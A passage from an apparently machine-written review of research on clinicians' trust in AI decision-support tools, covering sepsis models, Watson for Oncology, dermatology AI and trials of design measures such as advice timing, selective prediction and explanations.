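Clinicians may also stop using a tool because they are busy or tired. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

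Physicians' use of the system still fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held, a physician who used the system for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 13% eight hours later. Physicians were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests they saved it for cases where they thought it would help most.

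Bad advice is unlikely to explain this decline, since almost all of the advice was good. The system also had no measurable effect on length of stay, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Physicians under pressure may have concluded that opening it was not worth the time. This fits the complaints about sepsis alerts that interrupt urgent work, and the objections Michigan's nurses raised to their alerts during the first wave of COVID-19.

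Yesil attributes the loss of users to fatigue during shifts, but that explains only part of it. Hours on shift reset each day, so they cannot explain why physicians used the system less in the fourth week than in the first, unless the later shifts were longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned that the system seldom changed their decisions. The second explanation would be an effect of past experience, though with a tool that was accurate but not very useful.

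If the hospital had installed a new version in the third week, its records would have shown use falling after the update, and someone might have blamed the update or the memory of the previous version. Hospitals that switch to version 2 of the sepsis model could avoid this mistake by recording how long each nurse has been on shift and how many alerts she has received. They could then compare nurses who had worked with version 1 with recent recruits who had not, on the same ward and in the first hours of a shift, when tiredness should matter least. If the long-serving nurses still dismissed more of the correct alerts, workload would be a poor explanation. Recruits also differ in other ways, including clinical experience, so attributing the gap to version 1 would also require it to shrink as the long-serving nurses got to know version 2.

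## Doubts about particular groups of patients

A nurse may dismiss sepsis alerts for every patient or only for some, such as those with cancer. Population-specific doubt is a clinician's doubt that a tool works for a particular group of patients. It can be more accurate than a general opinion of the tool, because a tool often performs better for some groups than for others.

Clinicians may doubt a tool's advice about a particular group of patients for different reasons. A dermatologist may have read published evidence that image software misses more melanomas on dark skin. A paediatrician may remember two children for whom the tool was badly wrong. A doctor in Bangkok may have neither kind of evidence but believe that software from New York will not suit Thai patients. All three might ignore the advice, but each would need different evidence to change their mind.

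### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a tool gives correct advice for 810 of 900 adults (90%) and 60 of 100 children (60%), or 87% of patients overall. Suppose also that a doctor working alone is right for 75% of patients in each group.

| What the doctor does | Right decisions, adults | Right decisions, children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool for everyone | 810 | 60 | 870 |
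| Follows it for adults only | 810 | 75 | 885 |
| Decides alone for everyone | 675 | 75 | 750 |

Her doubt is sound as long as she confines it to children. If she also doubts the tool for adults, she makes 135 more errors. If her good experience with adults leads her to trust it for children too, she makes 15 more. Misplaced doubt causes more errors than misplaced trust here only because adults outnumber children. At a hospital with 100 adults and 900 children, misplaced doubt would add 15 errors and misplaced trust would add 135, and the same tool would be right for only 63% of patients.

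A doctor's own cases are weak evidence of whether a tool is less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate in every group, and a doctor sees five patients from each of ten groups, such as children, pregnant women and people on dialysis. There is a 57% chance that in at least one group the tool will be wrong for two or more of the five patients. She could easily conclude that it fails for pregnant women when the errors were due to chance.

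### What clinicians say about their patients

For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other prescribers at two US hospitals. All had worked with CONCERN for one to six months. CONCERN predicts whether a patient will deteriorate and shows the risk as a green, yellow or red circle.

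Both published studies and colleagues' stories mattered to the interviewees. One physician said they would be more inclined to use a score after reading a peer-reviewed study of it. Another said that stories of colleagues catching a deteriorating patient early "pull like a lot of weight". Schwartz and colleagues did not ask which would matter more if the two conflicted, so the interviews cannot show whether a good study of a score in cancer patients would outweigh a colleague's bad experience using it with one such patient.

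The clinicians judged CONCERN mainly by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient. A "bad case" that a clinician remembers may therefore be one in which the software was right. If a nurse worries about a patient whose circle stays green, she may trust the tool less even if the patient recovers without treatment. Mingels and Penders (2026) found that Dutch clinicians develop their own expertise by experimenting with AI tools at work, so their evidence about the tools could also rest on agreement with their own impressions.

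Several of the American clinicians doubted that software could handle unusual patients. A nurse pointed out that a fast heart rate is usually abnormal but is normal after a heart transplant. A physician described a patient with infections in a rib, a shoulder and a knee, and thought that no training data would include enough similar people. The same physician thought a tool trained only on intensive-care patients should be used only in intensive care. Another physician wanted studies of whether such models treat all populations fairly.

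These concerns are reasonable, but the nurse's example is a weaker objection to CONCERN than to most software, because CONCERN uses how often nurses measure vital signs and comment on them, not the heart rate itself. A nurse who knows that a transplant patient's fast pulse is normal may take no extra measurements, and the score could stay low. Clinicians' belief that their patients are different is relevant only if the difference affects the tool.

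Radiologists in one Singapore department put great weight on local validation, which means testing a tool on patients from the hospital or country that will use it. *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) reports a survey of 17 of them, each of whom had read at least 500 mammograms with AI. Their confidence in the software averaged 9.3 out of 10 if it had been tested on local data, 8.8 if its use followed national guidelines and 5.8 if the evidence came from the vendor's analyses. They disagreed much more about the vendor's analyses (standard deviation 3.2) than about local tests (1.0).

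The radiologists may have thought that Singaporean women differ from the women in the vendor's data, or they may have distrusted the vendor's analysis because the vendor has a product to sell. A rating for an independent study from another country would have separated the two concerns. The scores are also opinions about kinds of evidence, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone followed more of the software's advice after a local test.

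The researchers also interviewed ten radiologists from Singapore's three public healthcare groups, and some had doubts about particular groups of patients. Two said that AI mistakes changes left by earlier surgery or radiotherapy for signs of cancer. The American radiologists Nenow surveyed also complained about surgical scars, so the problem probably has more to do with patients' earlier treatment than with where they were screened. A hospital could check for the problem by running the software on old mammograms from women who had surgery and then stayed free of cancer.

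### A children's model tested on children

Designing a tool for children does not necessarily remove doubts about using it on them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports an independent test of one such tool in two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and the team met to consider sepsis. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported. A stricter test may explain part of the difference, because the researchers accounted for the alert threshold and the timing of alerts in practice.

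The alerts may still have helped. After the hospital introduced them, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Other changes over the same three years might explain some of the improvement. But a clinician who learns that a tool is less accurate in children than advertised should not assume it is useless for them.

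Sepsis was also rare in these departments, affecting 0.34% of visits after the alerts began. Rarity alone can make a tool look worse for children. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 5% of patients without sepsis, in both children and adults.

| Per 10,000 patients | Sepsis cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's emergency department (0.34% have sepsis) | 34 | 27 | 498 | 5% |
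| Adult hospital wards (6% have sepsis) | 600 | 480 | 470 | 51% |

A nurse who moves from the adult wards to the children's department would see alerts go from being right half the time to one time in 20. She would be correct to treat each alert as weaker evidence of sepsis, but wrong to conclude that the model is worse at telling sick children from healthy ones, or that a version retrained on children would necessarily solve the problem.

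### One sepsis model in nine hospitals

Doctors at large referral hospitals often say that their patients are sicker than those in published studies. Researchers could test whether this mattered for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's results at nine hospitals in one network. The AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. All nine results were below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

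Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This supports the doubts of doctors at referral hospitals and suggests that doctors at hospitals with fewer such patients had less reason to share them.

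The relationship between the model's AUC and the sepsis rate depends heavily on two hospitals, where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, 4% to 8% of patients had sepsis, and the rate was only weakly related to the AUC. The hospital with the third-lowest AUC, 0.60, had a lower sepsis rate than three hospitals where the AUC was about 0.7. A doctor therefore could not have predicted the model's accuracy at her own hospital from the sepsis rate alone.

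Results for whole hospitals also do not show which patients the model misjudged. If it did badly at a hospital with many cancer patients, it may have misjudged those patients or others. An oncologist would need results for cancer patients specifically before deciding to ignore the model's scores for them.

### Skin tone

Some published evidence concerns individual groups. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review of AI on darker skin, describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The model was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on darker skin. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would perform. A dermatologist who read about the test at the time may still assume that current models have the same weakness.

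A tool that is equally accurate for two groups may not help them equally. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The physicians listed up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI's suggestion and could add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. The basic version of the AI was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones.

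With this version, the share of correct leading diagnoses for the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians. But primary care physicians improved less on dark skin than on light skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

Since the AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, the wider gap probably came from how primary care physicians used its suggestions. They replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, too few to explain much of the gap. More likely, they adopted fewer of the correct suggestions for dark skin. Groh and colleagues think these physicians may know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Those who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate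 on dark skin than on light skin before they saw any advice.

Distrust of AI on dark skin could have the same effect. Audits of other dermatology models had often found more errors on dark skin, and a physician who knew this might have doubted the AI in the experiment too, although it worked equally well on light and dark skin. The experiment cannot separate distrust from lack of knowledge, because the researchers deliberately withheld the AI's accuracy. They could test for distrust by showing all physicians the same suggestions but telling half of them how accurate the AI is on each skin tone, or whose photographs its developers used for training. Learning that the AI works equally well should lead physicians to accept more correct suggestions for dark skin if distrust is the cause, but should make less difference if the cause is lack of knowledge.

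### Watson for Oncology outside the United States

IBM's Watson for Oncology based its cancer treatment recommendations mainly on US guidelines and the expertise of a New York cancer centre. Physicians at foreign hospitals complained that its advice was biased toward American patients and methods of care, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. This complaint could be tested because it was more specific than a vague sense that patients are different.

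Most researchers tested Watson by counting how often it agreed with local doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 such studies and found that agreement varied widely. In one Chinese study, agreement was 12% for stomach cancer and 96% for ovarian cancer, though the samples were small (42 and 24 patients). By this measure, a doctor who rejected all of Watson's advice because it was American would have been too sceptical about ovarian cancer.

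National differences explain some of the disagreement. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* describes cases in which the treatment Watson suggested was unavailable, too expensive or, in the doctors' view, too aggressive. But Wu and colleagues reviewed another Chinese study, of 1,977 people with breast cancer, in which clinicians attributed only 11% of disagreements to treatments that were unavailable in China. They attributed 33% to Watson departing from the US guidelines it was supposed to follow, a fault that would also have concerned American doctors.

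Agreement does not show who was right, though. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, came closer to finding out at a hospital in Bangkok. They paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments patients had received. When the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was Watson's. The table counts all the treatments the panel rejected, including both treatments in a pair when it rejected both.

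| Cancer | Pairs | Watson's option unacceptable | Hospital's treatment unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 36 (29%) | 33 (26%) |
| Lung | 88 | 24 (27%) | 9 (10%) |
| Colon | 70 | 11 (16%) | 3 (4%) |
| Rectal | 29 | 4 (14%) | 2 (7%) |

The panel rejected more of Watson's options than of the hospital's treatments. The difference was largest for lung cancer and small for breast cancer. In the 32 pairs where the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the hospital's 14 times. When they could not see the source, the oncologists showed no general dislike of the American advice.

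The comparison favoured the hospital's doctors because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices. It also favoured Watson, because the researchers, some of whom worked for IBM, included only cases where Watson's treatments were available in Thailand. This removed one of the main reasons for doubting Watson's advice. The researchers did not compare how long patients survived. Even so, the results support a narrower doubt than the one foreign physicians expressed. An oncologist in Bangkok had good reason to check Watson's advice on lung cancer carefully, but less reason to trust her hospital's breast cancer decisions over Watson's.

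### When a new release fixes the weakness

Suppose the manufacturer in the first example retrains its tool and reports that overall accuracy has risen from 87% to 90%. The new release may be right for 90% of children, up from 60%, with no change for adults. Or it may still be right for only 60% of children but for about 93% of adults. Both give the same overall figure, but only the first is a reason to stop doubting the advice about children.

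A doctor could also find out from her own cases that a new release is better for children, but slowly. Suppose she saw the old release advise on 100 children and get 60 right. Without the software she is right 75% of the time, and she will follow the new release for children once she believes it is right at least that often. If the new release is right for 90% of children and she gives her old experience full weight, the simple Bayesian model implies that she needs to see about 104 more cases before she follows it.

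A validation study could spare her the wait. If her hospital tested the new release on 200 children, it was right for 180, and she gave those cases the same weight as her own, her estimate would rise to 80% at once. If the same figures came from the vendor and she gave them half the weight, her estimate would rise to just under 75%, and she would still not follow the advice. The Singapore ratings suggest that many radiologists would make a similar distinction between hospital and vendor results.

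The test has to include enough patients from the group in question. If the tool is right for 18 out of 20 children, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70%, which is worse than the doctor's own. If it is right for 90 out of 100, the plausible range is about 83% to 94%. For rare conditions, one hospital may never see enough patients and would have to pool its results with others. Designers can also show clinicians how reliable a tool has been on similar cases, but those figures are only as accurate as the data used to calculate them.

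The second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but its AUC was lower at the two referral centres (0.82 and 0.85) than at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals (0.90 and 0.92). Doctors at referral centres should therefore have doubted version 2 less than version 1, but they were right to expect less from it than doctors elsewhere.

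The same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moved from Atlanta to Michigan and kept ignoring scores in the twenties would miss patients whom the model had correctly identified.

Wong and colleagues also checked version 2 for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major ones beyond those expected from differences in sepsis rates. This is good evidence against doubts about how well the model works for older patients, for example, at those hospitals. It is not evidence about children, whom the study excluded, or about hospitals that install the model without first adjusting it to their own patients, since all four systems in the study had made that adjustment. The researchers did not ask whether clinicians' doubts had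 faded.

How easily a doubt fades probably depends on where it came from. A doctor whose doubt comes from a published study may change her mind when a better study appears, if she sees it. A doctor whose doubt comes from the memory of a particular child may need to see the new release succeed with similar children. A general belief that local patients are different may persist despite many good foreign studies, and only a local test addresses it directly.

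Local tests can also go out of date. In a South Korean study of colorectal cancer that Wu and colleagues reviewed, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices for 64.2% of treatments for advanced disease. After insurers began paying for newer drugs, the figure fell to 20.3%, because doctors switched to those drugs and Watson kept recommending the older ones. A doctor who had found that Watson suited Korean patients would have needed to check again, although neither the patients nor the software had changed.

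## Trials of design measures

A validation study can measure how accurate a tool is, but a clinician still has to decide whether to accept the tool's advice about a particular patient. Designers have tried to help by changing when the advice appears, hiding advice that is likely to be wrong, adding reliability figures or explanations, and prompting clinicians to think before they accept a recommendation.

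A measure that only raises or lowers trust will reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If a measure made the clinician in the first example accept a fifth less of all advice, good and bad, she would follow less bad advice but also reject more good advice. A measure that helped her tell good advice from bad could reduce both errors.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right decisions |
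|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 25% | 50% | 70 |
| Less trust in all advice | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% | 60 |
| Better discrimination | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 20% | 30% | 78 |

In a trial that recorded only her responses to wrong advice, the first measure would appear successful, even though she makes ten fewer right decisions with it. Her acceptance rate alone would not show the benefit of the second measure, because she still accepts 70 recommendations.

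### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they can accept advice. A common method is to have clinicians record their own answer before the software shows its recommendation. This should reduce over-reliance, because they examine the case before the advice can affect what they notice. It could also increase under-reliance if they defend the answer they have already given.

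Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses first, while the other 43 physicians gave their own answers first. The software could then show the two sets of answers side by side, with comments on where they disagreed.

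Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

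The quality of the advice probably explains why answering first did not help more. The AI alone scored about 90%, so rejecting its advice was riskier for physicians than accepting it. With a less accurate tool, showing the advice first could easily do more harm, because it encourages acceptance.

The published scores do not separate good advice from bad, so they cannot be used to measure over-reliance or under-reliance. The closest available evidence is how scores changed after physicians in the second group saw the advice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice rather than from the advice.

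Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first also added about a minute and a half to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes.

The trial also suggested that the AI's second opinion was not always independent. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the software along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician could therefore mistake a repetition of her own diagnoses for independent confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the model produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

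A large dermatology experiment also found little difference in final accuracy between the two orders. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see an AI's suggestion before or after giving their own diagnosis. They still recommend that clinicians answer first because, as mentioned earlier, people in the study deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Among physicians who read an explanation written by a language model, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first.

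That figure is weak evidence. Each of the eight experimental conditions had about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The researchers also classed a physician as deferential if her only right answers were in cases where the AI was right. The AI was wrong in two or three of each physician's 12 cases, and physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. If the cases the AI got wrong were typical, a physician who ignored the AI would have had about a three-in-four chance of getting all of them wrong and looking deferential.

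Other experiments have produced conflicting results about the best order. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* cites one in which physicians made more accurate diagnoses when advice came after their own judgement, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when it came first. The radiologists rarely revised an answer they had already given, the under-reliance expected from this kind of cognitive forcing.

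### Late alerts and pharmacists' trust

A tool can also wait for the clinician's decision and alert her only if its result differs, which spares her from reading advice she does not need. In the pharmacist experiment, 50 US pharmacists checked 100 filled prescriptions with the tool's result visible from the start and another 100 with this kind of late alert. They learned after each check whether they and the tool had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

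The late version interrupted about one check in five, but the pharmacist had made a mistake in only 194 of the 1,031 interruptions (19%). Pharmacists were right about 95% of the time and the tool only about 80%, so most disagreements came from the tool's errors. The researchers had chosen images to lower the tool's accuracy from its usual 98.5%. At 98.5%, and with pharmacists making as many mistakes, roughly three quarters of the interruptions would have been justified.

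The finding mentioned earlier, that a false alarm reduced trust more when it came late, rests on a small difference. Trust reportedly fell by 18 points after a late false alarm that contradicted a correct decision, and by 16 points when the mistaken result was visible from the start. The paper's error counts also cast doubt on the finding. In each block of 100 checks, the tool was supposed to reject 16 correct medications and accept 5 wrong ones, so there should have been about 800 false alarms per block across the 50 pharmacists. The results list only 76 and 90 false alarms for the two versions, but 800 and 798 cases of the opposite error.

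The two labels may therefore be swapped. If so, a late false alarm lowered trust by 9 points and an early one by 13, the reverse of the reported finding. Even if the labels are correct, the paper reports only trust, not whether pharmacists later ignored good alerts. The paper is a poor basis for choosing when a product should give its advice.

### Withholding uncertain advice

In selective prediction, a tool gives no advice on cases where its advice is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. This should reduce over-reliance, because clinicians can't follow advice they don't see. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians decide these cases as they would without the tool.

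*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty getting enough oxygen), which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. For each case, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

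The first three cases came without AI. In the next six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition, even when the score was wrong. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any score the researchers had marked as harmful. The table covers only the conditions with harmful scores.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
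| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians apparently did not treat a withheld score as neutral. Some may have taken it to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to tick a box confirming that the AI's prediction could be either positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily.

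The researchers note that leaving a patient with respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than giving an unnecessary drug, so a hospital could see fewer errors overall and still harm more patients. The overall gain is also uncertain, because the main analysis compared each group with the cases done without AI, not with the other group.

A real product would probably do worse. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. A product would have to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, so it would show some errors and hide more good advice. Clinicians might also trust the remaining errors more, if they assume that the tool shows a score only when it is very likely to be right.

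### Figures about reliability

A tool can show how reliable its advice is instead of hiding doubtful advice. The simplest figure is overall accuracy. It is also the figure that products most often give, according to *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance.

Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its accuracy on similar earlier cases did, particularly when the AI was confident but wrong. This makes sense because accuracy on similar cases can help people decide which recommendations to reject, whereas overall accuracy is the same for every case.

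The result suggests that showing figures for similar cases reduces over-reliance. The effect on under-reliance is less clear, because the summary of the study does not separately report how often people rejected correct advice. The summary also describes the 272 people only as "participants", so they may not have been clinicians. Doctors know more about which cases are really alike, so they might benefit less from the display or disagree with its choice of comparisons.

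Such a display needs a large store of past cases with known outcomes. It will have the fewest cases to show for unusual patients, for whom it is most useful. If a tool was right for seven of ten similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 35% to 93%.

More information can also raise trust without improving judgement. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians chose treatments for 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, given results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from an AI model. They rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe how it had been tested, although they had just read about the tests.

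*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the strongest evidence for warnings about particular recommendations. In this trial, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

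Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier ChatGPT trial, which used a different model and different participants, flawed recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The warnings therefore seem to have helped considerably, but they did not necessarily make physicians better at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones. The published result combines all six cases, so it does not show how much physicians' scores improved on the three with flawed recommendations or whether they fell on the three with sound ones.

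The trial also tested both kinds of information together. Most of the effect probably came from the lights, since information about overall accuracy did not help Gurney's participants. The lights may help less in practice. When researchers plant an error, they alter a sound answer, and another model may easily spot the change. But models trained on similar material may share a model's own mistakes and give them a green light. Running three extra models for each recommendation also costs money and may take time.

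### Explanations

Many researchers and regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians check a tool's reasoning. If a heat map shows that the software based its diagnosis on a ruler next to the mole, a dermatologist can reject the diagnosis. This works only if the explanation is less convincing when the advice is wrong.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), directly measured the effect of explanations on reliance. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations showed parts of earlier images that the model identified as similar.

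| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimates clearly helped. The explanations made no significant difference to errors, agreement or appropriate reliance, defined as relying on the model when it was more accurate than the participant and not when it was less accurate. The small improvement with explanations might have come from practice, because every participant saw them last.

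Under-reliance was the more common mistake. When shown explanations, participants failed to follow a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it. However, sonographers normally measure the fetus, and the participants had no training in judging its age by eye. They might have been better at rejecting worse advice in their usual work.

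Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who they would be. By the end of the study, participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice.

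Explanations have done better in some trials. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested 116 clinicians and found that explanations raised their trust and confidence but not their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The improvement was unrelated to experience. The explanations in these studies pointed to features that dermatologists already look for, so they may be easier to check than a comparison of ultrasound fragments.

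A particular risk of written explanations is that a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any diagnosis. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 lay people, who judged whether moles were cancerous with help from an AI that was right in 10 of 12 cases. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
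|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each step down the table helps more when the AI is right and harms more when it is wrong, so it only trades under-reliance for over-reliance. Written explanations gave the best overall results because the AI was usually right. If people kept reacting in the same way, written explanations would do worse than a prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

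Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall, but these physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. They were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students relied more on the AI in the same task, which suggests that expertise offers some protection, but a test on easier cases would show how much.

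Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians' accuracy rose most with a prediction alone. It rose by about 26 points, compared with 18 points with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they read the explanations.

According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate in an earlier randomized trial by Jabbour's group, and there too visual explanations did not remove the harm.

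An explanation that arrives after the clinician has decided may have almost no effect. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) had 12 British radiographers read X-rays of arms and hands before seeing a heat map and then the AI's verdict. The radiographers disagreed with the heat maps on 45.8% of abnormal examinations and almost never said they would change their minds. The experiment could not show whether they relied on the AI too little, because the researchers used the radiographers' majority opinion as the correct answer.

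Atomic fact-checking software breaks a recommendation into separate claims and checks them one at a time. These claims are easier to verify than a general account of the model's reasoning. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) tested the method on cancer treatment advice in a randomized trial with 356 clinicians and found that it increased trust.

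More trust is an improvement only if clinicians place it in sound recommendations. A clinician who can see that one claim out of eight lacks support might reject a bad treatment plan she would otherwise have accepted. She might also see that the other seven are marked as supported and stop reading. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to count how many sound and unsound recommendations clinicians follow with and without the claim checks. Checking individual claims could also miss an omission, such as a plan that never mentions the patient's kidney disease.

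### Accountability, warnings and training

Reminding clinicians that they are responsible for the decision might make them check advice more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 Chinese physicians. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change the diagnosis if the AI disagreed. Four groups of 24 received different messages about responsibility.

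| Message | Right final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians beforehand that they were fully responsible made no difference. A reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Sharing responsibility seemed to lower accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

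Physicians who received the reminder agreed with the AI more and changed more of their diagnoses than physicians who received no message. The two groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the reminded physicians must have gained by using the advice better, probably by accepting more of it when it was right. The reminder may therefore have mainly reduced under-reliance.

Physicians who shared responsibility with the AI also changed more diagnoses but ended up with fewer right answers, perhaps because they accepted advice less selectively. Liu and Wu did not report how often physicians followed right and wrong advice, so neither explanation is certain. The reminder cannot help when physician and AI make the same mistake, because it does not appear in those cases. It was also new to these physicians, who saw it in ten cases at most. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken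 its effect over time, as has happened with many other pop-ups.

General warnings look weak by comparison. Everett and colleagues reminded both groups that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it, so the trial cannot show whether this helped. Lyell's students received a similar warning but still missed most of the dangerous prescriptions when the alerts were wrong. Clinicians in the selective-prediction study undertreated patients even though they had to confirm in writing what it meant when the tool gave no prediction.

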